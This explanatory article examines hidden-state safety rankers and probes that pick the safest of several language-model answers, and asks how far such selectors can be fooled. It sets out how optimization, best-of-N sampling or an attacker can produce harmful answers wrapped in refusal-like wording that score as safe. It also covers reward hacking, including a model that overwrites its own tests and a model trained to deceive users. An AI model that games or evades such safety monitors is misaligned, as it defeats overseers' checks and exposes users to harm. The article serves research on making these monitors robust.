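# Can outputs be optimized to look safe to a selector that reads hidden states?

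## How a system chooses the safest of several answers

A language model can answer the same request in many ways, and when the request is dangerous, some of those answers may be harmful and others not. In one family of safety methods, the system generates several answers, gives each a safety score and returns the one with the highest score. The component that scores and chooses is called a *selector*. Selectors have mostly worked from the text of the answers, often with the help of a second language model. A *hidden-state ranker* instead uses numbers that the language model computes internally as it processes each answer. *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking* (Du, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes one built specifically for safety.

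The score is only a measurement of safety, though, so a process that optimizes hard for high scores may find harmful answers that score well. The selector would then return answers it is meant to reject. How likely this is depends on what the score measures and what process is optimizing against it.

### Many answers to one prompt

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it outputs a probability for each possible next token. In the book's example, the model receives "So long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, the system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs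 the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the model then assigns 0.77 to "the". The process repeats until the answer is complete.

Because of the random draw, the same *prompt*, the text a user submits, can lead to different answers. With the four probabilities above, two runs agree on the first word only about a third of the time (0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08² ≈ 0.33), and an early difference changes the probabilities of everything that follows. An answer that opens with an apology will probably go on to refuse, while one that opens with "Sure" probably won't.

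The model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training has set, stay the same between runs. If a certain kind of harmful answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in one run, it has that chance in every run, so a system that generates more answers is more likely to produce it at least once.

### Hidden states and probes

The model passes each token through a series of layers, as Jurafsky and Martin describe. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for the token and produces a new list, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The list at a given layer is the token's *hidden state* there, also called an activation. It typically holds 4,096 numbers in models of the size that Du and colleagues used. Because the layers mix in information from earlier tokens, the hidden state at the last token of an answer can reflect the whole answer.

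An intermediate layer is often better to read than the last one, since the last layer is used to predict the next token and may discard other information. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compares the layers of three models on a standard set of text-analysis tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, with average gains of between 2 and 16 percentage points. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language Ranker*, got their best results from layers about 60% of the way up the model.

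A *probe* is a small classifier that reads one property, such as harmfulness, from hidden states. To make one, engineers collect texts with labels (harmful or harmless), run them through the language model, save the hidden states and fit the probe to predict the labels. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, an account of Google DeepMind's work on its own models, give the simplest version, the linear probe. It multiplies each number in a token's hidden state **x** by a weight, adds up the products, and averages the result over the *n* tokens of the text:

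score = (**w**·**x**₁ + **w**·**x**₂ + … + **w**·**x**ₙ) / *n* + *b*

Here **w** is the list of probe weights and *b* is a constant. Another function converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as a probability. The language model has to compute the hidden states anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Monitoring every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of the service, according to Kramár and colleagues.

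A score like this can be used to select an answer through *best-of-N* sampling, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) set out formally in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*. The model draws *N* answers independently for a single prompt. The system records the hidden states for each answer, computes one score per answer and returns the answer with the highest score. Their score estimates whether a piece of reasoning is correct, not whether it is safe, but the procedure is the same for either property. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a recommender system, in which one stage produces candidates and another ranks them. They built one ranker that scores each answer alone and another that considers all the candidates together, so that an answer's score can depend on the other candidates.

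### The score and what it stands for

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, distinguish true safety from a learned estimate of it. An answer to a given prompt is either truly safe or not, but the system cannot evaluate this directly. Instead, it estimates safety as a number between 0 and 1 and accepts an answer when the number reaches some threshold. The estimate is a *proxy score*, a measurable stand-in for the quality that the designers care about. The accepted answers can include both safe answers and harmful ones that were scored too high. A harmful answer that a selector or filter treats as safe is a *false acceptance*.

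Designers use proxies because measuring the real property directly costs too much. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether a model had properly corrected its own factual errors. They had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade examples, then trained probes to imitate the grades. Running the probes cost roughly a ninetieth as much as running the grader. But the grader was also a proxy, and a probe trained to imitate it will tend to copy its mistakes as well as its good judgments.

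A toy example shows how a reasonable-looking probe can produce a false acceptance. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first, *r*, goes up with cautious and apologetic wording. The second, *u*, goes up with the amount of usable dangerous detail. The trained probe's score is 2*r* − *u*, where higher means safer.

| Answer | *r* | *u* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short refusal | 1 | 0 | 2 |
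| Some warnings, then working instructions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Many warnings, then fuller instructions | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The probe gives the refusal and the middle answer the same score, although only one of them is safe, and it ranks the worst answer first. Adding 1 to *r* and 2 to *u* never changes the score. Answers with the same score lie along a straight line, and the score changes only when an answer moves off that line. If a single hidden state has 4,096 numbers instead of two, a linear score ignores 4,095 independent directions. A more complex probe can replace the line with a curve, but it still reduces thousands of numbers to one.

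A safety score can discard information and still work well. It should ignore, for example, whether an answer is in French or English. In the toy example, the score −*u* would have ranked the refusal first and the worst answer last, even though it discards just as much information. But real hidden states don't have a coordinate labeled "dangerous detail", so training has to find suitable weights from examples. If cautious wording and the absence of instructions nearly always occurred together in those examples, a probe that relies on the wording will fit them almost as well as one that doesn't. The error goes unnoticed until something produces answers that have one without the other.

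### Three sources of pressure on the score

Such answers can turn up by chance, as a result of training, or because someone wants them.

When a system draws many samples and keeps the one with the highest safety score, it can choose an unsafe answer by chance, without anyone intending harm. The selection process can draw more candidates, but it doesn't change the prompt or the model's weights. It has each candidate's score but no information about what produced it. The score has no effect on what the user receives if there is only one sample, but with a thousand, the user receives the highest-scoring answer, which may be unusually safe or may have a score inflated by an unusually large error. Wachi and colleagues study this case, holding the prompt fixed and searching over the model's outputs. They contrast it with *jailbreaking*, in which a person looks for prompts that get past a model's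 safeguards.

Training the generator on the score has a deeper effect, because it changes the weights and therefore the probability of every later answer. In reinforcement learning, the system samples answers, scores them and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a model this way, with a penalty each time a probe flagged its output. The training process received only the reward, with no information about how the probe worked. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a more direct method, which works backward through the probe to calculate how a small change in each of the generator's trainable weights would change the score. The optimizer therefore does not need trial and error to find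 which changes would improve the score.

It also matters which model supplies the hidden states. If the probe reads the model being trained, training can improve the score by changing either the text or the hidden states the model computes for the same text. A *frozen scoring model* prevents the second kind of change. It is a separate copy with fixed weights that processes the generator's text and supplies the hidden states for scoring. Prasad and colleagues trained with this arrangement, then reused their reward probes to pick the best of several samples, so training and selection both optimized against the same score. Even with a frozen scoring model, training can still change the text to improve the score. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that long training against a frozen scoring model eventually filled the answers with moralizing passages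 or repeated refusals, which received low harmfulness scores but were of little use.

An outsider who wants a harmful answer from a chatbot can affect the candidate answers only through the prompt. A spammer has more direct control over a search engine's candidates, because the spammer writes the page that the engine will rank. Pressure from an outsider can also add to the pressure from selection. A hostile prompt raises the share of harmful candidates, and the selector then picks the highest-scoring answer from a worse pool.

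NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attackers by how much they know about a system. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what comes back from ordinary queries, and a white-box attacker knows everything. Gray-box attackers fall in between and may know, for example, a model's design but not its weights. Attackers of a selector can be ranked in a similar way, starting with someone who gets no feedback. A user who receives the final choice learns which answer won, but not by how much. Someone who can see the scores also learns which of two failed attempts came closer. An attacker with the weights of both the model and the probe can calculate what would raise the score, much as the more direct kind of training does. If the selector is built around a publicly downloadable model, anyone can compute the hidden states, even if the probe stays secret.

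NIST acknowledges that full access is a very strong assumption. Testing under it shows how a system holds up in the worst case, including against attackers who know its defenses.

### Ranking answers and flagging them

Much of the evidence about probes comes from systems that compare each score with a fixed threshold, instead of ranking answers, and flag whatever falls on the wrong side. (These probes usually score harm rather than safety, which only reverses the sign.) A stricter threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones, so developers usually set it by deciding how many false alarms they will tolerate. Wong and colleagues set theirs so that the probe would wrongly flag 5% of harmless examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic calibrated several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a public collection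 of chatbot conversations.

A ranker has no threshold. It uses only the order of the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change which answer it picks. A pure ranker also always returns an answer, so if all *N* candidates are harmful, even a perfect ranker returns a harmful one, whereas a filter could reject them all. Ranking is easier in one respect, because it only requires ordering answers to the same prompt, while a threshold works well only if a score of 0.7 means much the same thing from one prompt to the next.

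Accuracy figures therefore don't carry over between ranking and filtering. Du and colleagues tested their ranker by having it choose between a safe answer and a harmful one, which doesn't show how many harmful answers would pass a fixed threshold. A harmful answer only has to meet that threshold to get past a filter, but to win a ranking it must outscore every safe candidate in the same batch, which may be harder or easier depending on how those candidates score. Some systems both filter and rank. In the design that Wachi and colleagues analyze, a safety filter removes some candidates and a separate quality score determines the winner among the rest, including any harmful ones the filter missed.

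### What a convincing test would measure

Counting a probe's mistakes on a fixed set of labeled answers is a natural and worthwhile test, but those answers weren't optimized to influence the probe's score. Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked during training. They could establish this because they checked the outcome separately. In one task, the model could cheat on programming problems by overwriting the code that tested its solutions, and they could detect this without using the probe.

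Cunningham and colleagues applied the same principle to human attackers. Participants tried to get a protected system to give detailed answers to forbidden questions, and language models graded the answers against a list of criteria for each question. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model with no safeguards.

The corresponding test for a hidden-state ranker would put the score under one of the three pressures, then have a judge that played no part in the scoring decide whether the answer the system returns is harmful. The result means little unless it is reported with the strength of the pressure, such as the number of samples or training steps, or the number of queries and the kind of access. The test should also measure usefulness, because otherwise a system that refuses everything would score best. The judge also shouldn't share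 the ranker's weaknesses. If cautious wording sways the judge as it swayed the probe in the toy example, the instructions wrapped in warnings will pass both.

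## How hidden-state rankers work and how accurate they are

Du and colleagues' Safety Representation Ranking adds a small trainable ranker to an existing language model to pick the safest of several finished answers. Two similar rankers pick the answer most likely to be correct. They have been tested on more tasks and against stronger baselines, so their results help in judging the safety ranker.

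### Safety Representation Ranking step by step

The language model reads the user's request, and the system saves the hidden state at the request's last token. The model then writes several answers, and the system saves the hidden state at each answer's last token. This second hidden state can reflect both the request and the answer.

A single projection matrix compresses each hidden state, whether from the request or an answer, into a much shorter vector. The short vectors then pass together through one transformer block, the kind of layer that makes up the language model. Inside the block, each vector can take in information from the others. An answer's final vector therefore depends partly on the other answers, and its score can change when they do.

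Write **q** for the request's final vector and **a**ₖ for the final vector of answer *k*. The answer's score is the cosine similarity of the two:

sₖ = (**q**·**a**ₖ) / (|**q**| |**a**ₖ|)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Search engines use the same measure to match pages to queries, but the safety ranker uses it to separate safe answers from harmful ones. Training adjusts the projection and the block until safe answers point the same way as the request and harmful ones point elsewhere, whatever the subject, so a high score doesn't mean that the answer is on topic.

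To train the ranker, the system turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, using a function called softmax:

pₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + …)

The constant τ, the temperature, controls how sharply the shares respond to the scores. Suppose a safe answer scores 0.5 and a harmful one 0.3. With τ = 1 the safe answer's share is 0.55, and with τ = 0.1 it is 0.88. Cosine similarity is always between −1 and 1, so without a small τ the shares would be fairly equal even if the ranking were perfect.

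The target gives equal shares to all the safe answers and nothing to the harmful ones. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another. Du and colleagues trained on pairs with one safe and one harmful answer, and in that case the loss simplifies to

loss = ln(1 + exp(−(s_safe − s_harmful)/τ))

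With τ = 0.1, the loss is 0.13 when the safe answer leads by 0.2, 0.02 when it leads by 0.4, and 2.13 when it trails by 0.2. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the ranker has in the wrong order or nearly tied. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, nothing in training makes a score of 0.5 mean the same thing for two different requests. A filter with a fixed threshold would need that consistency.

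### Two rankers that look for correct answers

The Language Ranker of Zhang and colleagues has nearly the same architecture, and the two papers share three authors. Its listwise form passes all the candidates through a transformer block together, as the safety ranker does. Its pointwise form runs each answer separately through a small network trained to predict whether the answer is correct. The two forms performed almost equally well, so comparing the candidates directly seems to add little. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the listwise form raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 46.3% and the pointwise form raised it to 45.8%. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the pointwise form reached 75.2% and the listwise form 74.8%.

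Zhang and colleagues also trained two reward models, which are language models that read an answer's text and output a score. One started from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the other from the model that had written the answers. Across three base models and three kinds of task (mathematics, coding and calling software functions), the Language Ranker scored within about two and a half points of the larger reward model, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The Language Ranker has fewer than half a million trainable parameters, and its listwise form trained on the coding task in 67 seconds on an ordinary processor.

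The baseline exaggerates the gains over the base model. Llama's first sampled answer was right on 25.1% of the MATH problems, and the listwise ranker raised that by 21 points. Zhang and colleagues had sampled at a temperature of 1.5 to get varied answers, which makes unlikely tokens more common. When Guo and colleagues sampled the same model at 1.0, on their own selection of MATH problems, a single answer was right 47.2% of the time. A good part of the 21 points may therefore come from avoiding errors caused by the high temperature.

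Two further results fit the explanation that the ranker mostly learned to recognize derailed text. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the request's vector with a fixed one, accuracy fell only from 46.3% to 44.2%, and a ranker trained on coding problems still reached 43.4% on mathematics. But a ranker that had found a general sign of sound reasoning would also behave this way. Replacing the request's vector also doesn't hide the question completely, because an answer's hidden state already contains information about the request.

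The reward that Guo and colleagues designed is simpler and reads more. For every token *t*, the system joins the hidden states from all the layers into one long vector **h**ₜ. Two sets of weights then produce two numbers from it, a reward *r*ₜ and a gate *g*ₜ between 0 and 1 that sets how much the token counts:

*r*ₜ = **w**·**h**ₜ + *b*

*g*ₜ = σ(**v**·**h**ₜ + *c*)

R = (*g*₁*r*₁ + *g*₂*r*₂ + …) / (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + …)

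Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If one token has a reward of 2 and a gate of 0.9, and another has a reward of −1 and a gate of 0.1, the answer's score is 1.7, although the plain average of the two rewards is 0.5. For Llama 3.1, the whole reward has about 270,000 weights.

On MATH, it raised that model's accuracy from 47.2% with one sample to 55.4% with four, 59.4% with 16 and 62.6% with 64. The best of seven text-based reward models reached 53.4% with 64 samples. This is good evidence that hidden states carry usable information about an answer's quality, but it is less clear what information the reward uses. Guo and colleagues found that the tokens that moved the score most were numbers, mathematical symbols, the words "answer" and "boxed", and the marker that ends the model's turn. They conclude that the reward picks out the key parts of the reasoning. But they also prompted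 the model to put its final answer in a box, and on two of the six datasets warned it that anything else would count as wrong. A scorer that only checked whether an answer had finished in the required format would weight some of the same tokens.

| Ranker | What it reads | Candidates scored together? | What counted as a good answer in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Representation Ranking | Last token of the request and of each answer | Yes | Wording typical of a refusal |
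| Language Ranker | Last token of the request and of each answer | Yes in the listwise form, no in the pointwise form | A matching final answer, code that passes its tests, or a correct function call |
| Linear reward | Every token of the answer, at every layer | No | A matching final answer |

Developers can also use such scores before a model is finished. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) describes a method that computes a safety reward from the model's own representations and uses it to reorder training data instead of live answers.

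### What the safety ranker scored

In the main test, the safety ranker scored one safe and one harmful answer to the same request, and was correct if it scored the safe one higher. It was correct about 88% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When Du and colleagues trained it on one collection of harmful requests and tested it on another, accuracy fell to between 77% and 86%. Developers of deployed probes also see accuracy fall when the inputs change.

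Accuracy on other kinds of harm was uneven. On requests involving infringement, which Du and colleagues treat as a test of privacy, it ranged from 90% to 98% across three models. On questions about social bias it averaged 52.5%, when guessing between the two answers would score 50%. The ranker therefore had almost no ability to tell those answers apart, though Du and colleagues describe the result as moderate accuracy with room for improvement.

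In a second set of tests, the model wrote its own answers to harmful requests, some of which were disguised by known jailbreaks, and the ranker chose which answer to return. Du and colleagues compared the ranker's choices with the answers to which the model gave the highest probability. The requests came from three public collections: HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which test resistance to attacks, and SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests.

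| Requests | Model | Safe without the ranker | Safe with the ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Qwen | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| HarmBench | Mistral | 54.4% | 63.3% |
| SORRY-Bench | Qwen | 84.3% | 86.2% |
| SORRY-Bench | Mistral | 46.2% | 67.2% |
| JailbreakBench | Qwen | 16.3% | 38.8% |
| JailbreakBench | Mistral | 32.9% | 39.2% |

The ranker helped both models on all three benchmarks. Averaged over the two models, the share of safe answers rose from 68.5% to 73.3% on HarmBench, from 65.3% to 76.7% on SORRY-Bench and from 24.6% to 39.0% on JailbreakBench. The gains varied widely between models, and nearly all of the HarmBench gain came from Mistral. Qwen's HarmBench score rose from 82.52% to 83.22%, which is consistent with 118 and 119 safe answers out of 143, so the gain was probably a single request. The largest improvement, Qwen on JailbreakBench, is consistent with a rise from 13 to 31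 safe answers out of 80.

Even with the ranker, about six in ten answers on JailbreakBench were unsafe. The ranker may have misjudged some of these, but in other cases the model may have written no safe answer to choose from. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on having varied candidates.

They also checked whether the safety ranker harms ordinary use. Qwen wrote ten answers to each MATH problem, and the ranker, trained only on safety data, chose one. Accuracy stayed between 68.5% and 69.1%, compared with 68.7% without the ranker. The Language Ranker reached 74.8% with the same model and number of candidates, so the hidden states contained information about which answers were right, but the safety ranker didn't use it. A model has little reason to refuse a math problem, so this check couldn't show whether the ranker prefers refusals to helpful answers. Harmless questions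 that sound dangerous, such as how to store household chemicals safely, would have tested that.

### Whether it learned harm or refusal

Du and colleagues labeled the ranker's training answers as safe or harmful by looking for words such as "Sorry", which usually opens a refusal, and "sure", which usually opens a compliant answer. This rule is simple and often right, because safety-trained models tend to refuse in stock phrases. But the labels depend only on wording, and they are the ranker's only information about harm. An answer that apologizes and then gives dangerous instructions could be labeled safe, and one that begins "Sure" but steers the user away from danger could be labeled harmful.

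A keyword search for the same words would score 100% on any test set sorted by this rule, without using hidden states. An accuracy of 88% to 90% on such a set would therefore mean that the ranker had nearly matched a keyword search. The cross-dataset results don't rule this out. Refusals sound much alike whatever the request, so a ranker that had learned only how refusals sound would also work across datasets.

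The results on bias fit the suspicion that the ranker relies on refusal wording. The benchmark asks questions about people from different social groups, and biased and fair answers may both be short, direct and free of apology. A ranker that relied on refusal wording could not distinguish such answers, so its accuracy would be close to 50%, as it was. Alternatively, bias could be a different property from the harms in the training data, and a ranker trained on weapons and fraud might not recognize stereotypes. The high score on infringement fits both explanations, because a model can refuse those requests.

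The live results don't separate the two possibilities, because when a model writes several answers to a harmful request and only some refuse, choosing the one that sounds most like a refusal will usually make the outcome safer. This could be useful in practice, but it would be weak against answers that sound like refusals and aren't, which optimization against the score would tend to produce.

It would help to know how well a text-only ranker does on the same pairs. Du and colleagues compared their hidden-state ranker with a reward model built on GPT-2. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the GPT-2 reward model came last among the trained rankers in all nine comparisons, and in one it did worse than taking the model's first answer. The larger reward models did about as well as the hidden-state rankers. An advantage over GPT-2 may therefore be due more to GPT-2's age and size than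 to the use of hidden states.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the safety ranker paper, later found the same kind of problem in probes that classify requests. Probes for malicious requests did poorly on unfamiliar data, and controlled experiments confirmed the researchers' suspicion that the probes had learned superficial patterns instead of harmful meaning. These probes read what the user wrote, whereas the safety ranker also reads the model's answer, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But it makes the refusal-wording explanation considerably more likely, since both methods train a small classifier on a language model's internal states and rely on it to find the intended property.

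### A selector that ignores hidden states

A direct way to test whether a ranker uses anything deep is to compare it with one that can't. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. The model answered each synthetic logic question four times, and a probe chose one of the answers using the hidden states of the complete answers. On the 39 held-out questions where the model gave both right and wrong answers, the probe chose a right answer 34 times, compared with about 23 expected from random choice.

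Kirin then built a selector that used only surface features: the answer's length, a length ratio, whether the answer contained a final-answer line, and whether it hit the token limit. This selector picked a correct answer 35 times. In 34 of the 39 groups, at least one answer never reached a readable conclusion, usually because the model ran out of tokens. In 26 groups, avoiding such answers guaranteed a correct choice. The probe's result, though well above chance, is therefore no evidence that the probe measured the quality of the answers' logic.

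Kirin removed the shortcut by sampling again until all four answers to each question had a readable conclusion. That left 32 held-out questions with both right and wrong answers. Random choice would have picked a right answer on about 21 of them, while the surface selector did so on 24 and the probe on 27. The probe may be better than the surface selector, but with so few questions the difference could also be luck. The 95% interval runs from 6 percentage points worse to 25 points better.

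In the same study, Kirin trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of each answer to predict, before the model had stated a conclusion, whether that conclusion would be right. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the first set of questions, the probe reached 0.758, against 0.515 for a baseline that used only the model's confidence in its words. On a second set, Kirin gave the baseline some facts about each question, such as how many reasoning steps the question needed, and the baseline reached 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Much of what the probe predicted could also be predicted from the difficulty of the question.

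A selector only compares answers to the same question, so accuracy at comparing answers to different questions is of no use to it. When Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe ranked the right one first in 74% of 73 pairs. A simple classifier that counted words in the same stretch of text reached 75%, so the information the probe used was real but also available in the wording of the text. On grade-school mathematics problems, the probe ordered only 53% of such pairs correctly, and the uncertainty range included chance.

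Kirin also describes two mistakes that had inflated earlier results on the same model. In one, a random split put examples from the same source item in both the training and test sets. In the other, the preferred answer always came first in the test, and a scorer had learned to favor the first position. Any ranker that reads its candidates together could learn this bias. Kirin's later ranking probe avoids it by scoring the difference between two hidden states, **w**·(**h**₁ − **h**₂), so swapping the answers only reverses the score's sign.

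The equivalent baseline for a safety ranker would be a selector that returns whichever answer opens most like a refusal. If the two did equally well, the test would show no benefit from reading hidden states. Hidden states might still help on answers that sound safe but aren't, or the reverse, so a fair comparison would need many such answers.

### A probe that passed its test and then inverted

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines what happens when two properties, such as wording and content, always agree in the training data. In the game used for the experiments, the model's instructions contain a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and tell a rival the opposite. A researcher trains a probe to read the true bit from the hidden state just before the model answers.

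Suppose the researcher trains the probe only on conversations with allies, where the true bit is always the bit the model is supposed to say. A probe trained to find the truth and one trained to find the prescribed answer would receive identical labels, so they would be the same probe. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. More conversations with allies wouldn't help, and neither would testing on held-out ones, because the two bits match in those too.

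When the user is a rival, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit. Under one version of the instructions given to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, such a probe classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. On rival conversations, its AUROC was 0.080 for the true bit, meaning it put more than nine in ten pairs in the wrong order, and therefore 0.920 for the prescribed answer. A second probe, trained under different instructions, also classified all of the same ally conversations correctly, so ordinary validation could not distinguish the two. On the same rival conversations, however, the second probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.986.

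In another model, Gemma 2, which was trained through rewards to deceive rivals, probes trained only on ally conversations averaged 0.006 on rival conversations, while probes trained on a mixture of both scored 1.000. The hidden states therefore still contained the true bit in a form that a linear probe could recover. The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the mixing itself contributed.

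Ambiguous labels don't always produce an inverted probe. In two other cases the model had learned to give rivals the same answer every time, and probes trained only on allies still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. Because the labels are ambiguous, the developer can't tell from validation which kind of probe training has produced.

The game is much simpler than a safety test. The answers are one token long, and in the main experiments the bit appears in the instructions, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. Still, the safety ranker's training data have the same structure, with refusal wording corresponding to the prescribed answer and safety to the truth. If wording and safety always agree in the training data, the labels don't distinguish between them. Keyword labels are worse because they follow the wording when the two disagree.

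Jayabahu proposes training on cases that separate the two properties, but points out that someone monitoring for deception may have no confirmed examples of it. Developers of a safety ranker can get examples more easily, because people can write or collect harmful answers that open with an apology and safe answers that open by agreeing to help, and can label both by reading them. Training on these would remove one shortcut, but the ranker could still rely on others that nobody had thought to separate from safety, such as length, formatting or an unusually formal tone.

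### What held-out accuracy says about optimized answers

A held-out test uses answers that the ranker hasn't seen, but they usually come from the same process as the training answers. The safety ranker's results show that it can order many pairs correctly on unfamiliar requests, including requests from other collections. Its 89% accuracy still means that the harmful answer scores higher in about one pair in nine, even when no one is trying to cause errors. A held-out test can show that a ranker is unreliable, but a good result doesn't show that it will stay reliable when answers are optimized to score well.

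Pairwise accuracy is also a poor guide to how a ranker performs on larger batches. Suppose the scores of safe and harmful answers are independent and follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for the ranker to order 89% of pairs correctly. If a batch contains nine safe answers and one harmful one, the ranker picks the harmful one about 0.2% of the time. If it contains one safe answer and nine harmful ones, the ranker picks a harmful one about 41% of the time. A successful jailbreak shifts the batch from the first situation toward the second without changing the pairwise accuracy. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, and the outcome depends heavily on the highest-scoring harmful answers, which are the rarest and the hardest to measure.

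Even a perfect test result does not rule out such answers. If a ranker makes no mistakes on 500 independent pairs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. A selector that draws hundreds of answers per request, or serves millions of requests, will encounter cases much rarer than that.

A ranker's measured accuracy also depends on where the test answers come from. Kirin trained ranking probes on public collections of good and bad answers, many of which people had made by corrupting correct ones. The probes did well on held-out answers of the same kind. But their AUROC was only 0.35 to 0.48, no better than guessing, when they had to pick out correct answers from the model's own samples on 16 questions. The test was small, but it is a reason for caution about any ranker whose accuracy was measured on prepared pairs. The live results of Du and colleagues are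 stronger evidence here because the model wrote the candidates itself.

A scorer can also work with one generator and fail with another. Guo and colleagues tested a text-based reward model called Eurus on multiple-choice mathematics questions. When Eurus chose among 16 answers from Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 60.6%. With answers from another model, Ministral, accuracy fell from 56.6% for a single sample to 48.4% when Eurus chose among four, 34.6% among 16 and 27.2% among 64. The hidden-state reward, which was trained on Ministral's own answers, raised accuracy to 78.0% on the same questions. This counts in favor of hidden-state rewards, although that training also gave it an advantage over a general-purpose reward model.

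None of these tests involved an attacker who knew about the ranker. Du and colleagues report that their ranker improves robustness to adversarial prompts, and the live results support that for the jailbreaks they used, which were designed to make a language model comply. They report no test in which an attacker adapts to the ranker, for example by looking for prompts that lead the model to surround harmful content with refusal language.

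Selection can expose a scorer's errors even without an attacker. Wachi and colleagues kept the candidates and the safety filter fixed and changed only how many candidates the selector could choose from, up to 256. The selector made unsafe choices more often as this number grew, mainly because harmful answers that passed the filter outscored available safe ones.

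## What repeated sampling does to an imperfect safety score

Each extra sample gives a selector another chance to find a safe answer, but also another chance to find a harmful one that scores too high. Which effect is larger depends mostly on the few answers with the highest scores.

### The winner's curse

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N sampling to an auction. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bidder gets it. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay. The literature on this *winner's curse* goes back to a 1971 article on competitive bidding in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*.

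Suppose all the candidate answers are equally safe, and each score is the true safety plus a random error that follows a bell curve. The errors average zero over all the candidates, but the highest-scoring candidate's error averages 1.5 standard deviations with 10 candidates, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. This overestimate is harmless when all the candidates are equally safe, but it does damage when some are harmful and their errors are large enough to make up for their lower true safety.

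Reward models have had this problem for as long as researchers have used them to choose answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. By 2021, two research groups had used reward models to pick the best of several samples. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied *overoptimization*, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. They used a fixed "gold" reward model to stand in for the truth and trained a proxy reward model on its preferences, so they could compute the "true" value of as many answers as they liked.

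Khalaf and colleagues used the same design with small proxy models, which scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, where a quarter of the training labels were noise, the gold score rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, although the proxy score kept rising. In others, the proxy scores differed so much from the gold scores that it was best not to select at all.

### Why the highest scores matter most

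Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe the effect of best-of-N with a single curve. Sort all the answers a model might give to a prompt by score, and let *u* be an answer's position in that order, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let Q(*u*) be the average true quality of the answers at position *u*. For a safety score, Q(*u*) is the share of those answers that are safe. The expected quality of the answer that the selector returns is then

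V(*N*) = ∫₀¹ Q(*u*) · *N* *u*^(*N*−1) d*u*

The factor *N* *u*^(*N*−1) is the probability density of the winner's position. With one sample it equals 1 everywhere, so all parts of the range count equally. As *N* grows, it concentrates near *u* = 1. The chance that the winner comes from the top 1% of the range is 1% with one sample, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256.

A pairwise accuracy test draws its answers from the whole range of scores, so a fault confined to the top 1% barely changes the result. A small best-of-N test can miss the fault too. If two safety scores behave identically except in the top 0.1% of the range, a bound proved by Gui and colleagues limits the difference in their chances of returning a safe answer to at most 1 percentage point with ten samples, but allows a difference of up to 63 points with a thousand.

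How more sampling affects the quality of the top-scoring output depends on the kind of errors the score makes. Gui and colleagues first treat the score as true quality plus an error unrelated to quality. If the errors follow a bell curve, more samples never hurt, because extreme errors are so rare that an extreme score is more likely to come from real quality. If very large errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, extreme scores eventually become useless for judging quality, and the selector does no better than a random choice. With an intermediate kind of error, quality levels off as the number of samples grows.

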